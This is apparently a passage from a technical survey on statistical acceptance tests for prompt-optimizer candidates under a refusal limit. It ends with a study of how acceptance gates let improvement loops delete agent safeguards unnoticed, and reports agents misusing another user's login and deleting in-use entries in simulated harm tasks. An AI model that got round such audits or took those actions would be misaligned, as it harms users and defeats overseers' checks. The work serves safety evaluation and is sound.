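| 3B, greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 54 points |
| 3B, PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 74 points |

The difference in accuracy for the 3B model is within the variation between runs. PACE used about 18% fewer evaluations than the greedy rule (1,712 instead of 2,080 for the 1.5B model). A paired test with a fixed sample size also adopted only the real improvement, so most of the benefit came from using a statistical test at all.

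In another setting, no large improvement was available and the agent's answers were random. The greedy rule adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them didn't help. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy under this rule. PACE adopted fewer than one change per run.

The 5% guarantee applies to each candidate separately. Over 40 independent candidates that are no better than the current prompt, the chance of adopting at least one could be as high as 87%. ZayxShawn acknowledges this and reports that, with a correction across rounds, the check sometimes missed the real improvement.

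PACE's settings also limit which improvements it can detect. A candidate needs at least eight wins, which means a gain of at least 20 percentage points if each of the 40 problems counts once. That threshold is low enough for a planted improvement of 57 points but would block most ordinary ones. When ZayxShawn reduced the true gain to about 18 points, PACE captured 14 of those points on average.

None of these experiments measured refusals, and PACE's null hypothesis doesn't suit a refusal check. A candidate that refuses exactly as well as the current prompt would never pass. If the current prompt fails on 1% of harmful requests, even a candidate that fixes every failure would need about 800 requests to collect eight wins. The developer could use PACE to test whether the task score has improved, but would need a separate test for refusals.

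### A gate based on confidence sequences

Sengupta's gate is closer to what a refusal check needs because it can accept a candidate that is no worse. The gate, one of ten components in a system for agents that repair software, runs the current and proposed versions on the same tasks and computes a confidence sequence for the difference in reward. It takes the lower bound, subtracts an allowance for how much the change has shifted the distribution of rewards, and accepts the change if the result is above a small negative tolerance. The schedule above sets each test's share of the total error rate.

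There is no measured saving. The gate accepted no changes in the one live run that used it alone, on 52 software tasks with GPT-5.5. The agent solved 36 tasks in that run and 29 in the control run, even though both had the same configuration, which shows how noisy single runs are. Sengupta left the gate out of the full system because one round took about 90 minutes, compared with seven minutes for the other scheduled components combined.

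Sengupta also states that the guarantee for the whole loop is unproven. The individual statistical tools are sound, but the allowance for shifting rewards depends on a constant the developer has to assume. The rewards came from software tests, so the results provide no evidence about refusals.

The type of confidence sequence would also be a problem for a refusal check, because Sengupta's formula uses a fixed limit on how variable the differences can be. For differences between −1 and 1, the general limit is a standard deviation of 1. Narrowing the interval to two percentage points at a 5% error rate would then take about 27,000 harmful prompts, even if the two prompts being compared never differed. The exact calculation for new failures needs 149, because it accounts for how rarely failures occur. A refusal gate should use a betting test that also accounts for this.

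### Saving human labels

The remaining methods reduce the number of answers people have to grade rather than the number of model runs. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses the fact that two models' error rates can differ only because of inputs where their predictions differ. If the models disagree on less than 2% of inputs, the new model's error rate can't be more than two points higher, and nobody has to label anything. Otherwise, people label only a sample of the disagreements. In replayed model updates, this method certified 56% of the harmless ones without any labels.

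The guarantee does not cover open-ended answers that need a judge. Two refusals almost never have identical wording, so a developer would need a grader to sort answers into refusals and failures, and the grader's errors would affect which answers seem to agree.

*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) presents SOLD, a method for deciding whether an update has improved accuracy, worsened it or left it within a tolerance. A language model judge first estimates, for every prompt, the probability that only the new version is right, that only the old one is, and that both are right or both are wrong. SOLD does not assume these estimates are correct. It picks one prompt at a time for a person to label and uses each label to correct the judge's average.

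Four betting tests use these labels. One tests whether accuracy has risen by more than the tolerance, one tests whether it has fallen by more than the tolerance, and the other two together test whether it has stayed within the tolerance. Each test rejects its null hypothesis when its wealth reaches 2/α, which is 40 at a 5% error rate, instead of 1/α, which is 20. Any wrong decision requires rejecting one of two true null hypotheses, so halving the error rate for each keeps the total at 5%.

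SOLD's main contribution is how it chooses which prompts to label. The standard method, Neyman allocation, roughly concentrates on prompts where the judge is unsure. Suppose the judge is 99% sure that only the new version is right. If a person finds the opposite, the true outcome is nearly two points below the prediction on a scale from −1 to 1. Because Neyman allocation rarely samples such a prompt, that one label has to represent many others, and the correction is very large. The test must keep its bets small enough to withstand that correction, which slows it down even if the surprise never happens. SOLD therefore sets a minimum chance of selection for every prompt, and raises that minimum in proportion to the largest possible drop from the judge's estimate to the true result.

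These are the average numbers of labels that other methods needed for each one SOLD needed:

| Method | Simulations | EVOUNA (question answering) | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prompts, no judge | 2.45 | 2.39 | 5.41 |
| Balachandran's method | 2.88 | 2.59 | 6.65 |

No method made a wrong decision in any of the 28,800 runs on the two real datasets. However, the savings in labels shrink when the decision is close. In the EVOUNA cases where accuracy had improved by only 0.8 to 2.4 points more than the tolerance, labelling every answer that could matter took just 1.94 times as many labels as SOLD. Hsu and Shekhar, who estimate a single model's accuracy, found that random sampling sometimes beat their adaptive rules for choosing prompts.

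Zhou and colleagues tested only accuracy. For refusals, their method would be most useful when the grader is so unreliable that people have to read many answers. It wouldn't save model runs, because both versions have to answer every prompt before labelling starts. Its conclusion also applies only to the prompts in the pool. For a series of updates, Zhou and colleagues suggest a procedure that limits the expected share of accepted claims that are false. But an acceptance gate needs to limit the chance of any false pass, because accepting a single unsafe prompt is enough to put an unsafe system into use.

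## Dividing a fixed number of model runs

Early stopping shortens each test. A developer can save more runs by choosing which candidates to test and which harmful prompts to use.

### Screening before a large test

Suppose the developer can make 20,000 runs on harmful prompts, enough to test all 40 candidates on 500 prompts each. As before, ten candidates fail on 3% of harmful requests and have the highest task scores, and the other 30 fail on 1%. If the check allows eight failures in 500, each 3% candidate has a 3.5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the ten passes is 30% if their results are independent. With the Bonferroni correction for 40 candidates, the check can allow only four failures. That cuts the chance of any 3% candidate passing to 0.8%, but the check then rejects each 1% candidate 56% of the time.

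A two-stage design needs less than a third as many runs. The developer first runs all 40 candidates on 50 prompts and discards any that fail even once, which takes 2,000 runs. About 18 of the sound candidates and two of the bad ones remain. The developer then tests the five remaining candidates with the highest task scores on 760 new prompts, allowing each up to 12 failures, which takes another 3,800 runs. The correction only has to cover these five tests, because no other candidate can pass the second stage. Each bad candidate that reaches the second stage passes it a little under 1% of the time.

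The second stage needs new prompts because every survivor had only clean results on the old ones, possibly by luck. If the developer counted those 50 results towards the 760, a bad finalist's chance of passing would roughly double, to 2%.

The screen rejects the best-scoring sound candidate 40% of the time, though the procedure as a whole still certifies at least one sound candidate about 95% of the time. Allowing one failure in the screen would reject fewer sound candidates, but it works badly in this example. Between five and six bad candidates would survive on average, and because they have the best task scores, 75% of the time they would take all five places in the final.

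### Testing down the ranking

Another way to save runs is to test the candidate with the highest task score first, move to the next if it fails, and stop at the first one that passes. Every rejection leads to another test that a bad candidate could pass by chance, so the overall risk of a false pass is higher than for a single test. With the 521-prompt plan, the loop must reject all ten bad candidates before it reaches a sound one, and it adopts a bad one about 40% of the time.

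Unlike fixed-sequence testing, testing down the ranking continues after a candidate is rejected, so each test needs its own share of the error rate. The shares have to cover every candidate the loop might reach, even if it stops after two. A developer who plans to stop after five candidates can correct for five, but in this example would stop before reaching a sound one.

The corrected version needs few model runs when combined with Wald's sequential test. At the Bonferroni error rate for 40 candidates, the test uses about 260 prompts on average for a bad candidate and about 680 for a sound one, so rejecting ten bad candidates and passing the eleventh takes about 3,300 runs.

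| Design | Model runs | At least one 3% candidate passes | Best-scoring 1% candidate not certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 on 500 prompts, up to 8 failures | 20,000 | 30% | 7% |
| All 40 on 500 prompts, up to 4 failures | 20,000 | 0.8% | 56% |
| Screen on 50, five finalists on 760 | 5,800 | 2% | 45% |
| Down the ranking, uncorrected, up to 9 failures in 521 | about 3,000 | 40% | 42% |
| Down the ranking, corrected, Wald's test | about 3,300 | up to 1.3% | up to 6% |

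The last design performs best because the sequential test already screens candidates, dropping bad ones early without dropping a sound one for a single failure. If task scores had nothing to do with refusals, it would usually stop at the first or second candidate, after fewer than 800 runs on average. If all 40 candidates were bad, it would take about 10,400 runs and certify one of them at most 5% of the time.

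It needs a larger stock of prompts. Some sound candidates take more than 1,000 prompts to pass, while the two-stage design never uses more than 810. The comparison assumes the optimizer has finished writing its candidates. If it writes new ones in response to the check's results, the corrections for reused test sets apply.

### Finding the best prompt with few runs

Ranking candidates by task score also takes model runs. Statisticians study this problem as best-arm identification. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". Each arm pays out at random around an unknown average, and the aim is to find the arm with the highest average in as few pulls as possible. In the fixed-budget version, the number of pulls is set and the goal is to make a wrong choice unlikely. In the fixed-confidence version, the permitted error rate is set and the goal is to use few pulls.

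In *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) treat prompt selection as a best-arm problem with a fixed budget. Each candidate prompt is an arm, and running it on one task is a pull. One form of TRIPLE, their framework, uses sequential halving. It splits the budget into equal phases. In each phase, it divides the runs evenly among the remaining candidates and then drops the lower-scoring half.

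With 40 candidates, 2,000 task runs divide into six phases of about 333 runs each. Each candidate gets eight runs in the first phase, and the last two candidates get 166 each in the final phase. The winner's score is based on about 400 runs, compared with 50 if all candidates had equal shares. A second form, continuous rejection, can drop a candidate after any run. On GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, the two forms improved performance by an average of 3% to 16% over earlier selection methods that also ignored similarities between prompts.

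Sequential halving works less well on harmful prompts. After eight harmful prompts, a candidate with a 1% failure rate will have no failures 92% of the time, and one with a 3% failure rate will have none 78% of the time, so the first round of elimination would be close to random.

A refusal check also sets a limit to meet, rather than a second score to maximize. *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extends the elimination approach to this case with an algorithm called GENSEC. After each phase, GENSEC ranks the candidates that appear to meet the limit by task score, places the others below them by how close they come to the limit, and drops the bottom of the list. On two summarization benchmarks, versions of GENSEC recovered over 80% and over 90% of the performance of the best prompt within the limit, while the baselines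 recovered 20% to 50%.

Their error bound shows why refusals are harder than summaries. The number of runs needed grows with 1/gap², where the gap for a rival candidate is the smaller of two quantities:

- the rival's shortfall on the limit or on the task score, whichever is larger;
- the best candidate's own margin within the limit.

If the limit is a 97% refusal rate and the best candidate refuses 99%, the second quantity is two percentage points, so the gap can't exceed two points even for a rival that is 30 points worse at the task. GENSEC also assumes that at least one candidate meets the limit and always returns a candidate, so its output still needs a separate certification test.

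### Separate tests for task score and refusals

GENSEC measures the task score and the limit on the same run. A refusal check uses different prompts from the task, so the developer can choose whether to run a task prompt or a refusal prompt next. *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility* (Cai and Kandasamy, 2025) studies this version of the problem at fixed confidence. Its example is a search for the most potent drug among those that are safe enough, where potency and toxicity need separate experiments.

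Their algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's performance and for each of its feasibility measures, such as a failure rate. To keep the total error rate at δ with K candidates and N limits, each interval gets δ/[K(N + 1)]. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Form a focus group of the remaining candidates whose performance could still be the highest.
2. Pick two from the group: the one with the best measured performance, and the one among the others with the highest upper bound.
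3. Run a performance test on both. For either one that hasn't yet been shown to be feasible, also test the limit it seems most likely to break.
4. Remove any candidate that has clearly broken a limit, and any whose performance is clearly below that of a candidate known to be feasible.

If only one candidate remains in the focus group, the algorithm tests only its feasibility. It stops when that candidate proves feasible, or when no candidates remain.

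The number of samples depends on the easiest valid reason for removing each candidate. A candidate that outperforms the best feasible one can only go out for breaking a limit, and its cost is 1/(amount over the limit)². A feasible but weaker candidate can only go out on performance, at a cost of 1/(performance gap)². For a candidate that is both weaker and over a limit, the cost is the smaller of the two. The winner has to prove itself on both counts. If H is the sum of these costs, then for normally distributed results with a variance of 1, every method with error rate δ needs on average at least

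2H × ln[1/(2.4δ)]

samples. Cai and Kandasamy's algorithm comes within constant and logarithmic factors of this as δ becomes small.

They compared it with simpler strategies in simulations with five candidates and three limits. The table gives the number of samples each strategy needed for every one their algorithm needed:

| Situation | Feasibility first | Performance first |
|---|---|---|
| Every better performer breaks a limit | 0.58 | 3.09 |
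| Every candidate is feasible | 3.13 | 0.84 |
| Mixed | 4.00 | 3.47 |

In the first row, which resembles the running example, the simple strategy of checking feasibility first needed considerably less sampling than their algorithm. Performance-first did badly because it has to prove which candidate performs best before checking whether it is feasible. Testing down a ranking of prompts avoids that extra sampling by taking the measured task scores as they are. The order may then be slightly wrong, which means somewhat lower task performance but doesn't weaken the safety guarantee.

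The published algorithm would be impractical for rare failures with its current confidence intervals, which assume far more variation than a 1% failure rate produces. With 40 candidates, one limit and a 5% error rate, showing that a 1% candidate is below a 3% limit would take about 66,000 harmful prompts, even after adjusting the formula for yes-or-no results. A developer could keep the algorithm's rule for choosing the next test and replace the intervals with exact binomial or betting tests.

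*Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) has a similar name but addresses a different problem. In its setting, every experiment must be safe during the search, as in a trial that gives drugs to patients. A refusal check runs before deployment, so harmful answers are recorded as data and don't reach users.

### More runs on borderline requests

Most harmful prompts tell the developer very little, because nearly every candidate refuses them. Stratified sampling divides the requests into groups (strata) and chooses how many to test from each. The results then have to be weighted back to the mix that the deployed system receives:

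estimated failure rate = Σ (group's share of real requests) × (failure rate measured in that group)

Neyman allocation minimizes the variance of this estimate by making the number of prompts from each group proportional to W × √[p(1 − p)], where W is the group's share of real requests and p is its failure rate.

Suppose 10% of the harmful requests a system receives are borderline. A candidate with a 3% overall failure rate might fail on 28.2% of those and 0.2% of the rest. A random sample of 500 prompts would contain only about 50 borderline requests, whereas under Neyman allocation about half the sample would be borderline. An equal split of 250 and 250 gives an estimate as precise as one from about 2,000 random prompts. The raw failure rate in that sample would be about 14%, but weighting the groups 10% and 90% recovers the overall rate of 3%. For a candidate with a 1% overall failure rate,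 which fails on 8.2% of borderline requests and 0.2% of the rest, the same split is only as precise as about 1,050 random prompts.

Oversampling can also make a result less conclusive. If the candidate refuses all 500 prompts in a random sample, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.6%. If it refuses all 500 in the equal split, the simplest valid bound, which divides the 5% error between the groups, is 1.5%, because only 250 prompts represent 90% of the traffic. Stratification therefore helps most when the developer expects some failures and wants to measure their rate.

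The developer also has to find the borderline requests. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* suggests that a few answers per prompt miss many of them. In that 2026 study, increasing the number of answers per prompt from five to 150 barely changed Qwen 2.5 7B's unsafe-response rate (7.50% to 7.54%), but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554. A score based on the text and its embedding helped rank the apparently safe prompts by their risk of a later failure. The study uses these scores only to set priorities, not as calibrated probabilities.

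Scores like these come from past behaviour, and a new candidate might fail in a group that used to be safe. *TS-Neyman* (2026), which updates the allocation as results arrive, recommends a minimum number of tests in every group. The minimum matters even more for refusals, because a group with no failures so far has an estimated variance of zero and would get no more tests if Neyman's rule were applied literally.

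### Choosing prompts with another model's help

A smaller model can also help form the groups. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a small model answer each question ten times and sorted the questions into five groups by how much the meaning of its answers varied. They then allocated the larger model's tests across the groups. On four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, this reduced the number of labels needed for the same precision by an average of 22.9%.

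Liu and colleagues first tried weighting each question individually, dividing by its probability of selection. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) uses a correction of this kind because a plain average over deliberately chosen questions is biased. For long answers, however, Liu and colleagues found that individual weights did no better than random sampling. With individual weights, a rarely selected question gets a very large weight when it is selected. SOLD avoids this problem by using group weights, which depend only on how many questions are in each group, so the estimate stays unbiased even if the small model guides the selection poorly.

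The benchmarks had clear right answers and failure rates well above 1%, so the saving may not apply to refusals. Even if it did, reducing 500 prompts to about 390 would help much less than testing fewer candidates.

### When the weights are unknown

All of this assumes that the developer knows each group's share of real harmful requests. Many test sets don't include this information because their prompts were chosen for being difficult or varied. In the example above, the same test results imply a deployment failure rate of 1.6% if borderline requests make up 5% of harmful traffic and 5.8% if they make up 20%. Without knowing the actual share, the developer can't tell whether the candidate is above or below a 3% limit, and running more test prompts doesn't help.

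Some conclusions hold however the groups are weighted. If a candidate prompt fails more often than the current prompt in every group, its average failure rate is also higher. If every group's failure rate is below the limit, the average is too. A developer can also avoid estimating an overall rate by setting a separate limit for each group.

Estimating the weights takes fairly little work with access to logs. Classifying about 860 harmful requests chosen at random from the logs would measure a 10% share to within two percentage points. In the example, that leaves an uncertainty of about 0.6 points in the 3% candidate's failure rate. The classification requires no model runs on the candidates, and the same estimates can be used for all 40, although the shares will change as users and attackers change.

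### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Stratification doesn't help much if a failure is so rare that no test of practical size is likely to contain one. A model that refuses a request 999 times in 1,000 will nearly always pass a test that runs the request once, but a deployed system may receive such requests millions of times.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to that prompt shows the harmful behaviour. The highest of these probabilities tends to rise in a regular way as the number of prompts grows, so they measure the rise in a small set of prompts and extrapolate it to a larger one.

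The method converts each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples, suggests that for many distributions the top scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate the score expected for a larger number of prompts.

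Suppose the 1-in-100 prompt in a test of 1,000 has an elicitation probability p of 0.01%, and the 1-in-1,000 prompt has 0.1%. Then −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in rarity, the worst of 10,000 prompts would have a probability of about 0.6%, and the worst of 100,000 about 2%.

For the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average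 error of 2.4 and was too low 72% of the time. Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful answer across the whole deployment were off by an average factor of 20 when based on 1,000 prompts.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specified harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. The sentence is only a stand-in, since a model can give the same information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt and checked them for a key term. The average error fell to about a factor of 1.5, but these prompts had much higher elicitation probabilities. Sampling also can't measure very low probabilities. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) notes that a prompt's unsafe probability may be around one in a million, in which case ten answers would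 almost never include an unsafe one.

The forecast depends on only ten prompts, and it assumes that the test set reaches far enough into the tail for the straight line to hold. It also assumes that deployed requests come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their requests to the model, which would make this assumption false.

With 1,000 prompts and 100 answers each, one forecast takes 100,000 runs, five times the budget for all 40 candidates. The single-pass version takes 1,000 passes, which fits the budget, but it requires token probabilities that many commercial services don't provide. Its errors are also far too large to distinguish a candidate with a 1% rate from one with a 3% rate. Running the forecast once, on the candidate the developer intends to deploy, would make more sense.

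### Amplifying a failure to measure it

Another approach is to make the failure more common, measure how often it occurs, and work back to its original rate. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the classical form, importance sampling, which draws answers from a model altered to produce the rare event more often. It then weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The weights correct the distortion on average, but the altered model has to produce every important kind of failure reasonably often. If it doesn't, which *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage, a few answers carry huge weights and the estimate can collapse.

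Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, get around part of this problem for failures that safety training has made rare. They compare the model before and after that training and push the token probabilities in the opposite direction:

ln p_α = ln p_before + α × (ln p_before − ln p_after) − normalizing term

Setting α to −1 gives the trained model, 0 gives the earlier one, and higher values make the suppressed failure more common. ALE then works in three steps:

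1. Generate answers at several values of α and measure how far the token probabilities have moved. Nobody has to label these answers.
2. Use that scan to choose a value, α*, where failures should be common but still rising at a steady rate.
3. Generate and label 1,024 answers at α*. Count the failures, and compute from their token probabilities how fast the failure rate is changing with α.

The last step gives both a starting point and a slope, so the method can extrapolate to a target value of α:

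estimated rate = rate at α* × e^[(target − α*) × slope]

In the introductory example, Qwen3-8B must write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. At α* = 4.5 it fails 124 times in 1,024, or 12%. The trained model is 5.5 units away, so if the slope were 1.5 (an invented value), its estimated failure rate would be about 3 in 100,000. A slope 10% lower would more than double that estimate.

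Reichherzer and colleagues checked ALE against direct counts for 41 targets, with failure rates from about 3% down to a few in 100,000. The estimate was within a factor of three for 37 of them, and the median error was a factor of about 1.4. The largest errors were an eightfold underestimate and a fivefold overestimate, both on longer pieces of code. For one further pair of models, ALE returned no estimate.

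Importance sampling on the same answers worked well when the amplified model made the same mistakes as the target. When their mistakes differed, one estimate was 77 times too low and another 11 times too high. ALE's extrapolation was usually more accurate in those cases, but it relies on the logarithm of the failure rate following a straight line from α* to the target, which the data at α* can't confirm.

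### Whether amplification suits a refusal check

ALE isn't ready for use on every candidate. It compares two sets of model weights, while a prompt optimizer changes only the prompt. The formula could in principle use token probabilities under two different prompts, but Reichherzer and colleagues didn't test this. Their evidence covers one model, fixed prompts and short code, and the method requires token probabilities from both versions.

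ALE also requires many generated answers. Each pair of models took about 2,700 to 3,600 for a single coding task, including the unlabelled scan. Repeating that for 50 harmful prompts would take at least 135,000 answers per candidate. At the failure rates in the running example, ALE has little advantage over counting failures directly. A direct count of 1,024 answers from a candidate that fails 1% of the time gives about ten failures, with a typical error of about 30%, which is close to ALE's accuracy. ALE needs fewer answers than a direct count only when failures are hundreds of times rarer.

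In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate answers from the original model rather than an altered one, and periodically move the remaining budget towards partial answers that look likely to end in failure. They identify these from the model's internal activations, so the method can't be used with most commercial services either.

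*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that estimates the probability of a severe response using only prompts and responses. RareTrap starts with 1,000 random prompts, keeps the 10% with the most severe responses, and generates variations of those prompts whose responses are at least as severe. It repeats this until enough responses reach the target level. If reaching each of three intermediate levels has a 10% chance and 30% of the last group reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000.

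Each RareTrap estimate took between 200 and 3,700 runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the estimated probability that a response would exceed 6,000 tokens was 0.023%, based on 3,700 runs. Direct sampling would produce fewer than one such response on average in that many runs. In four settings where direct sampling was practical, the average RareTrap estimate fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling.

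These numbers are for very long and repetitive responses to prompts assembled from a small model's vocabulary. Using a different small model to generate the prompts changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as deployment rates. Adapting the method to refusals would require a realistic distribution of harmful requests and a severity score with steps between refusal and full compliance, since the search can't progress gradually on a pass-or-fail score. Even then, 3,700 runs for each of 40 candidates would total 148,000, more than seven times the original budget.

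## What acceptance gates did to safeguards in complete loops

A refusal check measures how a candidate behaves now but not how many safeguards produce that behaviour, so a loop that adopts one candidate after another can remove safeguards while every candidate passes the check. Liu and Long (2026) studied this problem in *Masked Erosion* by running 411 complete improvement loops under ten acceptance gates.

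The researchers measured two harms, misuse of another person's login and destructive clean-up of a computer system, rather than failures to refuse. In 393 of the loops, they made the safeguard deletions themselves. The results therefore show how gates respond to a deletion, but not how often real optimizers make one.

Refusal rates can also fall without a rise in harm. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna explicitly refused 46% of harmful requests, while an agent built on it refused only 8.7%. Attacks succeeded slightly less often against the agent (1.3%) than against the model itself (2.7%).

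### How one safeguard hides the loss of another

The loops edit a harness, meaning the prompts, notes and rules around a fixed model. In the first environment, AppWorld, an agent does tasks in simulated apps and has notes containing login details. In a harm task, the notes for the app contain another user's working login, which the agent doesn't need. A program records harm if the agent does anything in that user's account beyond logging in. No language model grades the runs, which avoids the grading errors described earlier.

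The starting harness has four safeguards:

- AUTH labels each note with its owner's name.
- VERIFY tells the agent to use a login from the notes only if it matches the requester's own.
- PROFILE tells the agent to check whose account it is in after logging in.
- CAUTION tells the agent to use only the requester's logins.

In the second environment, OpsSim, the agent clears old entries from a simulated operations service. The notes in a harm task suggest a shortcut that would also delete an entry still in use. One of OpsSim's four safeguards, CONFIRM, tells the agent to ask the owner before deleting anything.

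So and colleagues measured the harm rate for all 16 combinations of safeguards in each environment. These are some of the AppWorld results with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the agent:

| Safeguards in the harness | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| None | 69.2% |
| PROFILE | 41.7% |
| CAUTION | 16.7% |
| PROFILE and CAUTION | 5.8% |
| VERIFY | 0.8% |
| AUTH | 0% |
| All four | 0% |

The researchers call a harness protected if its harm rate is at most 5%. Either AUTH or VERIFY alone is enough to keep the harness protected, so deleting one while the other remains changes almost nothing that a test can measure. Such a deletion, which they call masked, still reduces the margin, the smallest number of deletions that would leave the harness unprotected. The full harness has a margin of 2. Without AUTH, the margin is 1, because deleting VERIFY would then raise the harm rate to 5.8%.

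### Why audits miss a masked deletion

After a masked deletion, the harm rate is still at most 5%. The candidate can therefore cause new harm, meaning harm that the current harness avoids, on at most 5% of harm tasks. If an audit runs both versions on k independent harm tasks, its chance of finding any new harm is at most

1 − 0.95^k

For four tasks, that probability is 19%. Most of the loops used batches of 40 tasks, of which about four were harm tasks. The measured rate of new harm from masked deletions was only 1.6%, so a four-task audit would catch one about 6% of the time. Deletions that left the harness unprotected caused new harm on 42% of tasks, which even a four-task audit would usually catch.

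Audits need many runs to detect small increases in harm. So and colleagues calculate that a gate needs about 200 pairs of runs to have an 80% chance of catching new harm that occurs at a rate of 0.8%. Telling an overall harm rate of 0.8% from one of 2.5% takes about 700 runs per version, with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power. A gate with a 5% limit on the harm rate would still pass the candidate, because both rates are within the limit.

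If two safeguards block exactly the same harms, a refusal check cannot detect the loss of one at any sample size. When two instructions in a prompt each make the model refuse the same requests, deleting one changes none of the answers.

### What each gate let through

In the planted-deletion loops, each round proposed deleting one of the remaining safeguards, chosen at random, and the gate compared the versions with and without it on a new batch of tasks. Most loops ran for eight rounds. The table shows six AppWorld loops per gate. The last column gives the harm rate when the researchers ran the final harnesses with a weaker model, Qwen3-30B.

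| Gate | Accepts the candidate if | Ended unprotected | Average final margin | Harm with weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | it solves more tasks | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Split-half | it is no worse on either half of the batch and better on one | 2 of 6 | 0.67 | 37% |
| Small audit | greedy passes, with no new harm on about four tasks | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Large audit | greedy passes, with at most 5% harm and no new harm in 120 runs | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
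| One-removed audit | greedy passes, and the candidate stays protected without any one safeguard | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| Paired test | McNemar's exact test finds a significant rise in tasks solved | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

Greedy acceptance removed every safeguard in four of the six loops. The deletions made little difference to task success, so the gate accepted them mostly by chance. It accepted 63% of masked deletions, and would have accepted about 36% of edits that changed nothing. The apparent gains didn't carry over to new tasks, where the final harnesses solved 36% and the original solved 40%.

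The paired test accepted only 4% of the proposed deletions. Six loops are too few to establish that the test is safe, since zero losses of protection in six still leaves a 95% upper bound of 39% on the loss rate. The test's 5% error rate also applies to each round separately, so the risk builds up. In the researchers' simulation, the chance of losing protection was below 1% after eight rounds, but 19% after 64 and 77% after 200.

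This caution also blocks real improvements. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the paired test accepted a 7.5-percentage-point improvement in 8% of simulated decisions, while the greedy rule accepted it in 96%.

The large audit kept every harness protected, but five of its six loops ended with a margin of 1. More harm runs couldn't have raised the margin, because most of the deletions the audit accepted caused no harm while another safeguard remained. In a version of OpsSim where each trap had only one safeguard against it, the same audit rejected all 23 deletions that the greedy rule would have accepted, and every loop kept all four safeguards.

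Subtracting a penalty for harm from the task score has the same limitation. When So and colleagues applied a penalty of 20 solved tasks per harmful run to the recorded AppWorld decisions, the rule accepted 17% of deletions that removed protection, down from 42% without a penalty. It accepted 56% of masked deletions, down from 57%.

### Why a larger task batch can be less safe

The paired test blocks deletions that pass by luck, but it accepts deletions that really improve the task score. Safeguards often lower that score. In OpsSim, for example, asking the owner uses one of the agent's steps. With a limit of three steps, DeepSeek solved 30% of harmless tickets with all four safeguards and 100% with none. Under the paired test, seven of 12 DeepSeek loops and all six GPT-6.1 Sol loops ended unprotected.

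Let g be the true rise in task success from deleting a safeguard, n the number of tasks in the batch, and σ the standard deviation of the difference between the two versions on one task. So and colleagues use the approximation

z = g√n / σ

chance that greedy accepts ≈ Φ(z)

chance that the paired test accepts ≈ Φ(z − 1.645)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the deletion gains nothing, z is zero. Greedy then accepts it about half the time (less often if ties are common), and the paired test accepts it at most 5% of the time. If the deletion does help, z grows with the square root of the batch size, and both gates become more likely to accept it.

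For example, suppose deleting a safeguard lets the agent solve another 10% of tasks and doesn't make it fail any it solved before. The deletion needs at least five new successes to pass McNemar's exact test. It passes 4% of the time with 20 tasks, 37% with 40, and 99% with 120.

The researchers tested this by controlling the cost of CONFIRM. They made the owner fail to answer on some tickets, so the agent couldn't finish them while the safeguard was in place. These are the numbers of paired-test loops that ended unprotected:

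| Task success lost to the safeguards | 20 tasks per batch | 40 tasks | 120 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | not run | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 8 points | not run | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 15 points | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | not run |

Before these loops ran, a simulation predicted how far a safeguard would have to lower the task score for half of the loops to lose it. The predicted drop was about 20 points with 20 tasks, 9 with 40 and 3 with 120. The results fit this pattern, but the 120-task batches drew repeatedly from a pool of 60 harmless tasks. Counting each task once would have reversed four of the ten acceptances in those loops, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for the exact 3-point figure. Of the 177 predictions the researchers registered across the whole study, 113 held and 49 failed.

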